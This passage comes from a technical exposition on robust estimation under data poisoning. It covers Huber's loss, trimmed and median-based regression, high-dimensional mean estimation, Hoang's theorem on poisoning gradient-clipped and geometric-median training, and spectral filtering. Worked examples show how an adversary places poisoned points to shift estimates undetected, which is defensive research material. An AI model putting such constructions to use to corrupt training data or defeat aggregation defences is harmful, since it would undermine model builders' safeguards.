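| Huber's estimator, k = 1.4 | ½ | 1.67 | 1.05 |

The last column shows how much efficiency each estimator gives up for protection when the data turn out to be clean. The median has the smallest maximum influence of any estimator in the broad class that Hampel studied, but it needs over 50% more data than the mean to be equally accurate. Trimming a tenth of the data from each end requires only 6% more.

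### Huber's loss

The fourth row of the table comes from Huber's 1964 paper. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances. Huber's loss is a compromise between them, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ k, and k|u| − k²/2 if |u| > k

The estimate is the θ that minimizes Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ). The derivative of the loss is the error, capped at k in either direction, so no example contributes more than k to the gradient. A very large k gives the mean and a k near zero gives the median. The breakdown point is one half, because once θ is far from all the clean values, each clean value contributes the full k in the same direction, and a minority of poisoned values cannot cancel their total.

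Huber proved that this loss is optimal in a specific sense. Suppose the clean data are standard normal and Q may be any distribution that is symmetric about the same centre. Among all translation-invariant estimators, Huber's has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, if k solves

1/(1 − ε) = P(|Z| ≤ k) + 2φ(k)/k

where Z is a standard normal variable and φ is its density. For ε = 5% this gives k of about 1.4. The variance is then at most 1.26/n, whatever symmetric Q the adversary picks, while it can reach 1.74/n for the median and has no limit for the mean. In the example with the worse instrument it is 1.30/n, against 1.80/n for the mean and the median.

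The proof identifies the worst Q, which places all its mass beyond ±k and produces a mixture that looks normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this mixture, so no competitor has a lower large-sample variance there. Every other symmetric Q gives Huber's estimator the same variance or less. Therefore, no competitor has a lower worst-case variance.

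The symmetry assumption is a serious limitation against an adversary. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2015), it removes bias altogether because errors on the two sides cancel, and Huber's original solution also takes the spread of the clean data as known. An adversary would put all the corrupted data on one side. This biases the estimate, and because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows, it matters more than the variance in a large sample. With 5% of the data far out on one side, Huber's estimator with k = 1.4 is off by 0.088 and the median by 0.066. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allow asymmetric contamination and look for estimators that keep a combination of bias and variance small.

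### The median's worst case

Let the clean data be standard normal and let the adversary add a share ε under Huber contamination. To push the median up as far as possible, the adversary puts all the poison above it. How far above makes no difference. A value b is then the median of the mixture if

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Under strong contamination, the adversary can do more harm by moving the lowest εn values to the far right. The median b of a large sample then satisfies Φ(b) − ε = ½, so b = Φ⁻¹(½ + ε).

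| Corrupted share ε | Worst bias, Huber contamination | Worst bias, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The biases are in units of the clean standard deviation. For small ε the Huber column is close to 1.25ε, as the influence function predicts. At ε = 25% the predicted bias is 0.31 and the true bias is 0.43. This fits a rule of thumb, which Loh reproduces from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues, that the influence function is quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to about half.

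### Why some error is unavoidable

No estimator can achieve a smaller bias than those in the first column, even with unlimited data and computing power. Diakonikolas and Kane sketch the argument for two normal distributions whose means are about ε apart. For data on the real line, we can find the exact distance.

Take b from the first formula above, and let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of N(0, 1) and N(2b, 1). Define

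f(x) = (1 − ε) · max{p₀(x), p₁(x)}

The two densities cross at x = b. The area under the larger one is Φ(b) on each side of the crossing, so the total area under f is 2(1 − ε)Φ(b), which equals 1 by the choice of b. Hence f is a probability density. It is also at least (1 − ε)p₀(x) everywhere, so we can write

f = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq₀

where q₀ is whatever remains, scaled to have total probability 1. This makes f a contaminated version of N(0, 1). By the same reasoning it is a contaminated version of N(2b, 1).

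Suppose the data come from f. The clean mean could be 0 or 2b, and every sample has the same probability in either case. No estimate is closer than b to both values, so for at least one of them the error is at least b with probability at least one half. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because it only helps us estimate f more accurately, and f is fully consistent with both means.

The median's worst bias under Huber contamination is exactly b, so the median is optimal. It is also optimal when the adversary can remove clean examples. If b = Φ⁻¹(½ + ε), the total variation distance between N(0, 1) and N(2b, 1) is 2ε, and their equal mixture is within ε of each.

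The unavoidable error also limits how much data is worth collecting. The random error of the median is about 1.25/√n. For ε = 1% under strong contamination, the worst bias is 0.025, and the random error falls to that level at about 2,500 examples. Beyond a few thousand examples, most of the worst-case error comes from the corruption.

### Weaker assumptions, larger errors

The proof used two Gaussians. If the clean distribution can come from a larger class, the adversary can choose a more harmful pair.

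Suppose we know only that the variance is at most σ². Let the first clean distribution always return 0. Let the second return 0 with probability 1 − ε and s with probability ε, where s = σ/√(ε(1 − ε)) makes the variance exactly σ². The mean of the second distribution is

εs = σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or about σ√ε

If an adversary adds copies of the value s to data from the first distribution until they make up a fraction ε of the total, the result is identical to clean data from the second. When ε = 1%, s is about 10σ and the two means are 0.1σ apart, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.05σ for one of the two distributions. For a Gaussian under the same contamination, the unavoidable error is about 0.013σ.

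If σ had no limit, the adversary could make both s and the gap between the two means arbitrarily large, so no guarantee would be possible here either.

Sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian, lie between the two cases. The top ε fraction of a standard Gaussian averages roughly √(2 log(1/ε)). Moving this fraction to the centre lowers the mean by about ε√(2 log(1/ε)), and the new distribution is still sub-Gaussian, so no method can tell which of the two was the clean one. This argument fails if we know that the clean data are exactly Gaussian, because the new distribution is not Gaussian.

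Diakonikolas and Kane give these three limits for the mean. The numbers in the table leave out constant factors and take σ = 1.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the unavoidable error | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.0026 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

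The logarithmic factor makes little practical difference, but weakening the assumption to bounded variance does. Reducing the corrupted share by a factor of 100 reduces the error by a factor of 100 for Gaussian data, but only by a factor of 10 if all we know is a bound on the variance.

The median attains the first rate but not the third, because the mean and median of a skewed distribution differ even when the data are uncorrupted. For example, exponential waiting times with mean 1 have a median of about 0.69. The trimmed mean attains the second and third rates.

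Suppose we trim a share 2ε from each end. At most half of the values trimmed at the top are poisoned, so at least a share ε of clean values lies at or beyond the upper cut-off. By Chebyshev's inequality, the cut-off is then within about σ/√ε of the mean, and the same holds at the bottom. The surviving poisoned values make up about a share ε of the data, so they can shift the average by roughly ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. The loss of clean values adds a second error. The adversary and the trimming together remove at most a share 5ε of them, and removing a small share a from a distribution with variance σ² changes its mean by at most about σ√a. The total error is therefore a constant times σ√ε, plus the usual random error.

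Limiting the influence of extreme values also helps with heavy-tailed data that no one has corrupted. If we know only that the variance is σ², the best general guarantee for the sample mean is an error of at most σ/√(nδ) with probability 1 − δ. Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Loh gives an error bound of σ√(4k/n) for k blocks, where k is 8 log(1/δ) rounded up. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of one in a million, the error bound is 10σ for the sample mean and 0.21σ for median-of-means.

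### Fitting a line: bad labels and leverage points

Since the median minimizes absolute distance, a natural way to protect linear regression is to minimize the sum of absolute residuals, Σ|yᵢ − w·xᵢ|. This is least absolute deviation regression. With one feature and no intercept we can rewrite the sum as

Σ |xᵢ| · |yᵢ/xᵢ − w|

Each example gives a slope yᵢ/xᵢ, and the fitted slope is the weighted median of these slopes, with weights |xᵢ|. An extreme label changes that example's slope but not its weight. If we add the poisoned example x = 1, y = −698 to the 99 clean examples with slope 2, its weight is 1 out of 100 and the fitted slope is still exactly 2.

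The poisoned example x = 693, y = −3466 has a weight of 693, against 99 for all the clean examples together, so the weighted median is the poisoned example's slope, −3466/693 = −5.001. Huber's loss with k = 1.4 also gives −5.001. With this example in the data, absolute loss gives almost the same wrong answer as squared loss.

An example like this is a leverage point: its input is extreme enough to pull the line towards it. The input multiplies an example's influence on a robust regression just as it multiplies the gradient. In Loh's formula, the influence of an example (x, y) is a fixed matrix times

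ψ(y − w·x) x

where ψ, the derivative of the loss, is limited for both Huber's loss and absolute loss.

Leverage isn't always harmful. A clean example at x = 693 with label 1386 would determine the slope of 2 more precisely than the other 99 examples together. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) therefore reserves the term "bad leverage points" for high-leverage points that also have a large residual from a robust fit, and recommends removing at least these.

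One remedy is to give examples with large inputs less weight. If we multiply each term of the absolute loss by 1/|xᵢ|, the fit becomes the ordinary median of the slopes, which is 2 for this data set. With d features, the corresponding weight is 1/‖x‖. This limits the influence of every example, but the limit rises as features are added. For normal noise, Loh gives a lower bound of d√(π/2)/E‖x‖ on the largest influence for any estimator that weights examples in this general way. If the inputs are standard normal, this bound is about 1.25√d, or 12.5 for a hundred features.

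### Trimmed regression

In 1984, Peter Rousseeuw proposed two other methods. Least median of squares chooses the line with the smallest median squared residual. Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, so it ignores the n − h examples that fit worst. In the one-poison example, both methods return slope 2 because it makes 99 residuals zero.

The breakdown point of least trimmed squares can be close to one half, even with leverage points. The method chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. Suppose there are n examples with d features, the adversary controls m of the examples, and any d clean inputs are linearly independent. If m ≤ n − h, at least h examples are clean, so the true line's trimmed sum is below a limit that does not depend on the poison. The fitted line's trimmed sum is no larger. At least h − m of the h examples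 it fits best are clean. If h − m ≥ d, the small residuals on these clean examples keep the weights within a bounded region.

The error of the fit therefore stays finite as long as m is no larger than either n − h or h − d. With 100 examples and 10 features, h = 55 protects against up to 45 poisoned examples. Least median of squares has nearly the same breakdown point, because a line with a small median residual must also fit about half the data. However, a high breakdown point only guarantees that the error is finite, and it can still be large.

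Least trimmed squares is hard to compute. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 examples out of 100, and Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, describe the equivalent problem of finding a sparse set of label errors as NP-hard. Researchers are still looking for practical ways round this, as in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022). Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, extend trimming to time series, where each observation is the output of one step and the input to the next. They replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to keep each observation with continuous versions, and note that their algorithm may depend on a good starting point.

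The usual shortcut is to fit a line, keep the h examples with the smallest residuals, refit the line to those, and repeat. Neither refitting nor reselecting can increase the trimmed sum, so the procedure converges, but it may converge to a line that doesn't minimize the sum. If it starts from ordinary least squares on the one-poison data, it fails just as deleting the worst-fitting examples did. With h = 90, the trimmed sum stays at about 4,400, while at slope 2 it is zero.

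Another search repeatedly draws d examples at random and fits them exactly, keeping the line with the smallest trimmed sum. It needs at least one draw with no poisoned examples. At ε = 10%, about 35% of draws are clean with 10 features, but only about one in 38,000 with 100.

Huber doubted that high-breakdown regression was the right response to leverage points. In a textbook passage that Pensia, Jog and Loh quote, he argues that if a sizeable minority of the data follows a different pattern, the statistician should separate the groups rather than suppress the smaller one.

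### Filtering the inputs first

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, deal with leverage points before fitting the line. Using only the inputs, their method finds the direction in which they vary most and randomly removes points, with those farther out in that direction more likely to be removed. It repeats this until no direction has too much variance, then runs Huber regression on the remaining examples. The Huber loss limits how much the residual contributes to each gradient, and the filtering step limits the contribution of the input.

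In the one-poison data, the obvious point to remove is x = 693, and removing it gives a slope of 2. The filter would not remove the example x = 1, y = −698, but capping the residual is enough in that case, where Huber regression with k = 1.4 gives a slope of 1.986.

The proof for clean inputs that have passed the filter uses two facts about the loss. Its gradient at the true weights is small, because it averages capped noise times inputs of limited variance. The loss also curves upwards around the true weights at a rate of at least some constant L in every direction. Only examples with residuals below the cap contribute to this curvature, but most examples do, and the filter ensures that no small group of inputs accounts for most of the variance in any direction. The distance from the true weights to the minimum is therefore at most the size of the gradient at the true weights divided by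 L.

With corrupted data the proof needs tighter control over what the filter leaves behind. Pensia and colleagues assume that the clean inputs have mean zero, identity covariance and bounded fourth moments, and that the noise is independent of the inputs. They first subtract examples in pairs to make the noise symmetric, which at most doubles the corrupted share. Under strong contamination of both inputs and labels, for noise of standard deviation σ and a suitable cap, the error is at most of order

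σ(√(d log d / n) + ε^(3/4))

plus a term for the failure probability. With Gaussian inputs, the last part improves to ε√log(1/ε), which is within the logarithmic factor of the best possible. The user needs only an upper bound on ε.

This guarantee assumes that the inputs have identity covariance. If their covariance is known only to lie within a constant factor of the identity, the error bound weakens to σ√ε. For Gaussian inputs at ε = 1%, with the constants set to 1, the bound is then 0.1σ instead of about 0.02σ. Someone with many clean, unlabelled inputs could use them to estimate the covariance and rescale the data.

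The same filter makes other classical methods safe, though with weaker guarantees. For the alternating version of least trimmed squares with m examples trimmed, the guarantee from Pensia and colleagues requires the squared inputs to be spread out. Along any direction, the squared inputs of any 2m examples must sum to less than a quarter of the smallest sum that the whole data set has in any direction. The one-poison data fails this condition because a single example contributes 480,249 of the total of 480,348. Without that example, the condition holds for m up to 12. Least absolute deviation regression after filtering has an error proportional to the average size of the noise, and more data does not improve the guarantee. But it has no cap to tune, so Pensia and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for the other methods.

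They tested the filter on simulated data with 200 examples, 40 features and true weights of length 1. Both the clean inputs and the noise were heavy-tailed. They set the labels of 20 examples to 200 and, for ten of these, also set every input coordinate to 10. Over 50,000 runs, ordinary least squares had errors between 18 and 150, and least trimmed squares without the filter had errors as high as 16. A filter that removed 30 points substantially reduced the errors of both trimmed and Huber regression. But the attack was crude, since the altered inputs were identical and far from the rest, so the evidence that the method withstands a careful adversary comes from the theorem.

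### Label errors that ignore the input

The guarantees so far allow an adversary to see the data. Pesme and Flammarion study a much weaker adversary and obtain a much stronger result. In their model the label is

y = w·x + noise + b

where b is zero for clean examples and can be any size for the corrupted share ε. The corruption b must be independent of both the input and the noise. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and no one has tampered with them.

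Under these conditions the estimate converges to the true weights for any ε below 1, even if most labels are wrong. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are 1 or −1 with equal probability, the true slope is 2, and 60% of the labels are too high by 100. Where x = 1, a corrupted example gives a slope of 102, and where x = −1, it gives −98. So 30% of the slopes are too high, 30% are too low, and the median is still 2. An adversary who could see the inputs would add 100 to the label where x = −1 and subtract 100 where x = 1. All the corrupted examples would then give a slope of −98, and since they are the majority, the median would be −98 too.

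The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on the absolute loss, with one example per step:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + ηₜ · sign(yₜ − wₜ₋₁·xₜ) xₜ

The step size ηₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and the final estimate is the average of all the iterates. Each example is used once, so the method can process a stream of data without storing it. It does not need to know ε or the noise level. Pesme and Flammarion prove that after n examples the leading statistical term in the expected squared prediction error is of order

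σ²d / ((1 − ε̃)² n)

where ε̃ is an effective corrupted share, always below ε when some labels are corrupted. Label errors that are small compared with the noise barely count towards it. In this term, an effective share of one half requires about four times as much data as clean labels would, and a share of 90% about a hundred times as much.

To handle this kind of noise, plain gradient descent only needs to use the sign of the residual instead of the residual itself. The independence assumption is reasonable for faulty sensors or data-entry errors that occur regardless of the input, but not when people mislabel the hard cases or an attacker chooses which examples to alter.

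## Why the obvious repairs fail in many dimensions

The median and the trimmed mean protect an estimate of one number. A gradient has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, so a robust version of gradient descent needs a robust mean of vectors. Most natural extensions of the median to vectors have errors that grow with the number of dimensions.

### Clean points are far from their own mean

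If X is drawn from N(0, I) in d dimensions, its squared length is the sum of d squared standard normals, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length therefore has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the length is about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever d is. At d = 100, about 95% of clean points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the distribution's mean, and fewer than one in a trillion lie within 5 of it.

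A poisoned point at distance √d is therefore no farther away than a typical clean point. The clean points lie in all directions and nearly cancel in the average, but the adversary can put all the poisoned points in the same direction. If they make up a share ε of the data, they move the mean by ε√d.

Suppose d = 100, 95% of the data are clean draws from N(0, I), and the other 5% are all at the point (1, …, 1), which is at distance 10 from the true mean. Suppose also that the sample is large enough for random error to be negligible. The sample mean is then off by 0.05 · 10 = 0.5. At d = 10,000, with the poisoned points at distance 100, it is off by 5.

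Simple checks do not reveal these points. Each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean. The distance from a poisoned point to a typical clean one is √200, or about 14.1, which is also the typical distance between two clean points. The poisoned points here are all identical, which would make them easy to detect, but the adversary can scatter them by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and variance 0.51. This keeps their typical length at 10 and still moves the mean by 0.35.

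Projecting the original data onto (1, …, 1)/10 does reveal the poisoned points, because they are at 10 while the clean points have standard deviation 1. But the defender doesn't know which direction to project onto.

### One coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. In the example, each median b satisfies 0.95 Φ(b) = ½, so b is about 0.066. This error is small, but all 100 coordinates have it, so the total error is 0.066 · √100 = 0.66. At d = 10,000 it is 6.6.

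This is worse than the mean because the influence function at one standard deviation from the centre is 1 for the mean and 1.25 for the median. The median limits the effect of extreme values, and the adversary has not used any. Trimming 10% from each end of every coordinate has the same weakness. The cut-offs fall at about ±1.25, so the poisoned value of 1 is kept, and the total error is about 0.63.

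The coordinate-wise median limits the damage from more distant points. If the adversary moves the poison in the 100-dimensional example out to distance 100, the mean is off by 5 and the coordinate-wise median is still off by 0.66. But its worst-case error grows as ε√d. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that its worst-case squared error is of order d · max(1/n, ε²), while the best possible is of order max(d/n, ε²). The coordinate-wise median therefore keeps its clean-data accuracy only up to about √n poisoned examples, while the best estimator keeps its own up to about √(nd). With n = 10,000, d = 100 and the constants set to 1, these limits are 100 and 1,000 poisoned examples.

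### Removing distant points

Any cut-off that removes points at distance 10 also removes nearly half of the clean data. A cut-off at 11.4 removes 2.5% of the clean points and none of the poisoned ones, so the error of the mean rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. An adversary who knows the cut-off can increase the error further by placing the poisoned points just inside it.

Pruning still helps, because it reduces an unlimited error to one of order ε√d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) use it as a first step for this reason in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. With high probability, the clean points all lie within a constant times √d of the mean, so a large enough cut-off removes none of them. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, note that an error of order ε√d can remain after the obvious outliers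 are removed. They also rule out maximum likelihood, since the maximum likelihood estimate for the mean of N(μ, I) is the sample mean.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point v that minimizes the total distance to the data, Σ‖xᵢ − v‖. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Unlike some other medians for vectors, it is easy to compute, because the objective is convex.

The derivative of ‖xᵢ − v‖ has length 1, so every example pulls on v with the same force however far away it is. Now move v a distance t from the true mean towards the poison. The clean points are about √d away, so their directions as seen from v barely change, and on average each pulls v back with a force of only t/√d. The poisoned points all pull forwards with force 1. The forces balance when

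(1 − ε) · t/√d = ε, so t = ε√d/(1 − ε)

In the example this gives an error of about 0.53, again worse than the mean. Lai and colleagues proved that the geometric median's error can grow in this way, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that the adversary can cause this growth just by putting all the outliers in one direction.

### Looking in every direction

John Tukey proposed a median for vectors that takes every direction into account. The Tukey depth of a point η is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through η:

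depth(η) = minimum over unit vectors u of the share of examples with u·xᵢ ≤ u·η

The Tukey median is the deepest point. For Gaussian data and Huber contamination, a short argument bounds its error in a large sample. Every hyperplane through the true mean has half of the clean data on each side, so the true mean has depth at least (1 − ε)/2, and the Tukey median is at least as deep. Suppose it lies at distance t from the true mean. The half-space that begins there and faces directly away from the true mean holds a share Φ(−t) of the clean data and at most all of the poison. Therefore

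(1 − ε)/2 ≤ (1 − ε)Φ(−t) + ε, so t ≤ Φ⁻¹(½ + ε/(1 − ε))

The bound does not depend on the dimension. It is about 2.5ε for small ε, and 0.13 at ε = 5%. It becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, which Chen and colleagues give as the highest breakdown point of the Tukey median.

| Estimator | Error at d = 100 | Error at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.63 | 6.3 |
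| Geometric median | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Tukey median | at most 0.13 | at most 0.13 |

For finite samples, Chen and colleagues proved that the Tukey median's squared error is of order max(d/n, ε²), plus a term for the failure probability, and that no estimator has a better rate. Higher dimensions therefore require more data but do not increase the error due to corruption. *Location and scatter halfspace median under α-symmetric distributions* (2025) gives a related bound without assuming that the clean data are Gaussian. The estimate's depth, measured on the clean distribution, falls short of the maximum by at most ε/(1 − ε) plus terms that shrink as n grows. How far a point of that depth can be from the centre depends on the distribution.

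It is hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that replaces the infinitely many directions with a finite set. Suppose every unit vector is within distance ½ of some direction in the set, and let a be the largest error of the ordinary median along any of them. For each direction v in the set, project the data onto v and take the median. Then use a linear program to find a point μ̂ whose projection onto each v is within a of that median. The true mean μ satisfies these constraints, so a solution exists, and the projections of μ̂ and μ onto any v differ by at most 2a. If μ̂ is at distance r from μ, their projections onto the v closest to the direction of the error differ by at least r/2. So r/2 ≤ 2a, which gives r ≤ 4a. In the example, a is 0.066 and the error is at most 0.26. With trimmed means in place of medians, the same method attains the σ√ε rate for data of bounded variance.

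The set needs roughly 2ᵈ directions or more. For d = 100 that is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer some 40 trillion years to check at a billion directions a second. Chen and colleagues offer a similar depth-based estimator of the covariance matrix for practical use in up to about ten dimensions. Finding the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard in general, but an estimate of similar quality does not require it. Since 2016, efficient methods have avoided the factor √d by looking for directions in which the data vary too much.

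### Clipped gradients and the geometric median in training

In training, the vectors are gradients. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes aggregating high-dimensional vectors as the main challenge for this kind of defence, and says the gradients of modern neural networks typically have more than 2³⁰ dimensions. At that size, √d is over 32,000. If clean gradients had variance 1 in every direction, corrupting 0.01% of the gradients could shift the mean by more than 3 without any corrupted gradient having an unusual length.

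Two common defences replace the average gradient in each step. Per-example gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit Δ and then averages:

(1/N) Σᵢ min{1, Δ/‖gᵢ‖} gᵢ

Geometric-median aggregation combines the gradients g₁, …, g_N by taking their geometric median. As long as clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, neither this rule nor the previous one lets the adversary choose the combined gradient freely. Hoang proved that if the model has enough parameters, the adversary can choose the model anyway.

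Let there be H clean examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters. Hoang's theorem assumes that the clean inputs are isotropic, meaning that rotating them does not change their distribution, as with a standard Gaussian. It also requires

D ≥ 169H²/P², D ≥ 1024 and H ≥ 6272 D ln D

For any target model w, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the clean data, there are P poisoned examples that make w a stationary point under either defence. The combined gradient at w is then zero, so gradient descent stays at w if it gets there. For small ε, H/P is about 1/ε, so the first condition requires ε√D to be at least about 13. The theorem and the error of the mean therefore both depend on ε√D.

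For linear regression, the proof has three steps. The first is to find how large a total pull from the clean examples the adversary can cancel with P poisoned ones. In the geometric median, each clean gradient pulls with force 1. The adversary can draw inputs from the same distribution as the clean ones and label them y = w·x, so that their gradients at w are zero. These P zeros hold the geometric median at zero unless the clean pulls add up to a vector longer than P. Under clipping at length Δ, the adversary instead gives each poisoned example a gradient equal to −1/P times the sum of the clipped clean gradients. This works if that sum has length at most PΔ, because each poisoned gradient then has length at most Δ and clipping leaves it unchanged.

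Second, the clean gradients mostly cancel when averaged. Each is the example's residual times its input, so it points in a random direction, which in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Even if every clean gradient has the correct sign, only a small part of it points towards the true model. Hoang shows that the average clean gradient has length at most 12/√D, or 12Δ/√D with clipping. A poisoned gradient can lie entirely along one chosen direction, so it can offset on the order of √D clean ones.

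Finally, with the stated probability, the sum of the H clean pulls differs from H times their average by at most 56√(2H ln D), which is less than H/√D by the condition on H. The total is therefore at most 13H/√D, which is no more than P when D ≥ 169H²/P².

Hoang states the theorem for logistic regression too, but part of that proof relies on the single-example construction that fails there.

### How large the model has to be

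With 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, the theorem requires a D of about 1.7 million. The condition on H then requires about 1.5 · 10¹¹ clean examples, and so over a billion poisoned ones, a scale that few linear models come close to.

However, the constants are loose. A random unit vector has a component of average size about 0.8/√D along any fixed direction, so 0.8 can replace 12, and the random part of the sum has a length of only about √H. With a million clean examples, 10,000 poisoned ones and D = 6,500, the clean pulls add up to at most about 9,950, just under 10,000, so the attack should already work. Hoang takes the theorem to mean that secure training at this ratio requires D below 1.7 million, but the theorem gives a size at which the attack succeeds and does not show that smaller models are safe.

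Training also does not necessarily end at a given stationary point. With the geometric median and noise-free labels, the true model is also a stationary point, because the clean gradients are all zero there and form a majority. The theorem does not determine which of the two stationary points a run will reach. The result is stronger for clipping. In linear regression, clipping a gradient at Δ is the same as using Huber's loss with the cap k = Δ/‖x‖. That loss is convex, so any stationary point is a minimum. If the clean examples below the cap span the feature space, w is the only minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to it.

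Weighting each example by 1/‖x‖, the earlier remedy for leverage points, has the same weakness. It reduces the clean examples' combined pull to about 0.8H/√D, no matter how far the model is from the truth.

The attack depends on the adversary choosing the inputs. Someone who can change only the labels has to push the model along the direction of the existing input. Hoang estimates that label flipping is √D times less harmful for this reason, and argues that it should not be the standard test of a defence. Limiting the range of the inputs may not help much, because the attack relies on the gradients' direction rather than their length.

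### Would a smaller model be safer?

If extra parameters help the adversary, discarding features might make training safer. Hoang tested this on simulated data with 5,000 clean examples and up to 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The true weight of feature i shrank as 1/√i, so the first features were the most useful, and the model used only the first d. The defences were the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, neither of which the theorem covers. The attacker sent false gradients directly, each a large multiple of the vector that pushed the model away from the true weights.

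The error first fell as d grew, because the model could use more information, and then rose until it exceeded the error of a model with all weights at zero. The best d was smaller with more poisoned gradients. Only 2 poisoned gradients among 5,002 badly degraded linear regression with the trimmed mean.

The shortage of data probably contributes to that last result. With n examples and d standard normal features, the smallest curvature of the average squared loss is roughly (1 − √(d/n))². At n = 5,000, this is 0.31 for d = 1,000 but 0.011 for d = 4,000. The same error in the gradient can therefore shift the weights by up to 3 times its size when d = 1,000 and 90 times when d = 4,000. The theorem, in contrast, assumes far more examples than parameters.

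Hoang found the same U-shaped curve on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The classifier was linear in d random features of each image, and training combined the gradients using trimmed means. The largest models did very poorly even though at most 1% of the data was poisoned. In one setting, each batch of 1,000 contained a single poisoned gradient.

### Which defences the theorem covers

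The theorem is about clipping and the geometric median. Hoang leaves open whether it extends to every robust aggregation rule, and it does not apply to one known defence for linear regression. With standard Gaussian inputs, which are isotropic, the error that corruption causes in Pensia, Jog and Loh's filtered Huber regression does not grow with the number of dimensions.

There are also better rules for combining gradients. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a robust aggregation rule hides the role of dimension, because it compares the rule's error with the total variance over all coordinates, which is d for a standard Gaussian. A stricter definition uses the greatest variance in any one direction, which is 1 for the same Gaussian. A rule based on filtering meets this stricter definition, and that can improve the error bound by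 a factor of √d.

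## Filtering: finding the corruption that matters

No single poisoned point in the 100-dimensional example looks unusual on its own, but they all stand out when the data is projected onto the right direction. In 2016, Diakonikolas et al. and Lai et al. independently found fast algorithms that use this.

Suppose the poison moves the sample mean by δ in some direction v. The poisoned points make up only a share ε of the data, so on average they must lie at least δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. Their average squared distance is then at least (δ/ε)², and they add about

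ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in direction v. In the example, δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, so the extra variance is about 5, while the clean data have variance 1. The dimension does not appear in this calculation. An adversary who wants to move the mean a long way has to leave a large variance behind, however many features there are.

The direction of greatest variance is also quick to compute, because it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Power iteration approximates it by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix. Computing the Tukey median, by contrast, requires searching exponentially many directions.

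This does not identify every poisoned point. If the adversary scatters points in random directions at distance √d, they may be impossible to tell from clean ones. But such points nearly cancel in the average, and Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an algorithm only has to detect the outliers that matter for the estimate.

### Stability

The argument took it for granted that the clean points have variance close to 1 in every direction. An adversary who can delete clean points may spoil this, so the proofs need a clean sample that keeps nearly the right mean and variance after any small deletion. Let S be a clean sample of n points from a distribution with mean μ. It is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ ≥ ε, if every direction v and every subset S′ with at least (1 − ε)n points satisfy

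|average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ

|average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

(In this section δ is a distance, not a failure probability.)

For a large standard Gaussian sample and ε = 5%, the smallest δ that satisfies both inequalities is about 0.11. Deleting the top 5% of points along v moves the mean by 0.109, the most that deleting 5% can move it, so the first inequality requires δ to be at least 0.109. Deleting the 5% farthest from the centre, on both sides, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76, so the second inequality requires δ²/0.05 to be at least 0.24, which makes δ at least about 0.11.

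For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε). If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε, and the second inequality just bounds the variance by a constant. Diakonikolas and Kane prove the sub-Gaussian case by first considering a single direction, where the worst deletion cuts off a tail. They then extend the bound to all directions using a finite set of directions that nearly covers them.

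The defender never sees the clean sample and so cannot check its stability. It has to follow from the assumptions about the clean distribution.

### When the sample mean is safe

Let T be the data after an adversary has replaced a share ε of a stable sample, and let μ_T be its mean. By the certificate lemma, if the largest eigenvalue of T's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, for some λ ≥ 0, then μ_T is within order δ + √(ελ) of μ. The defender can compute this eigenvalue from the corrupted data without knowing which points are poisoned.

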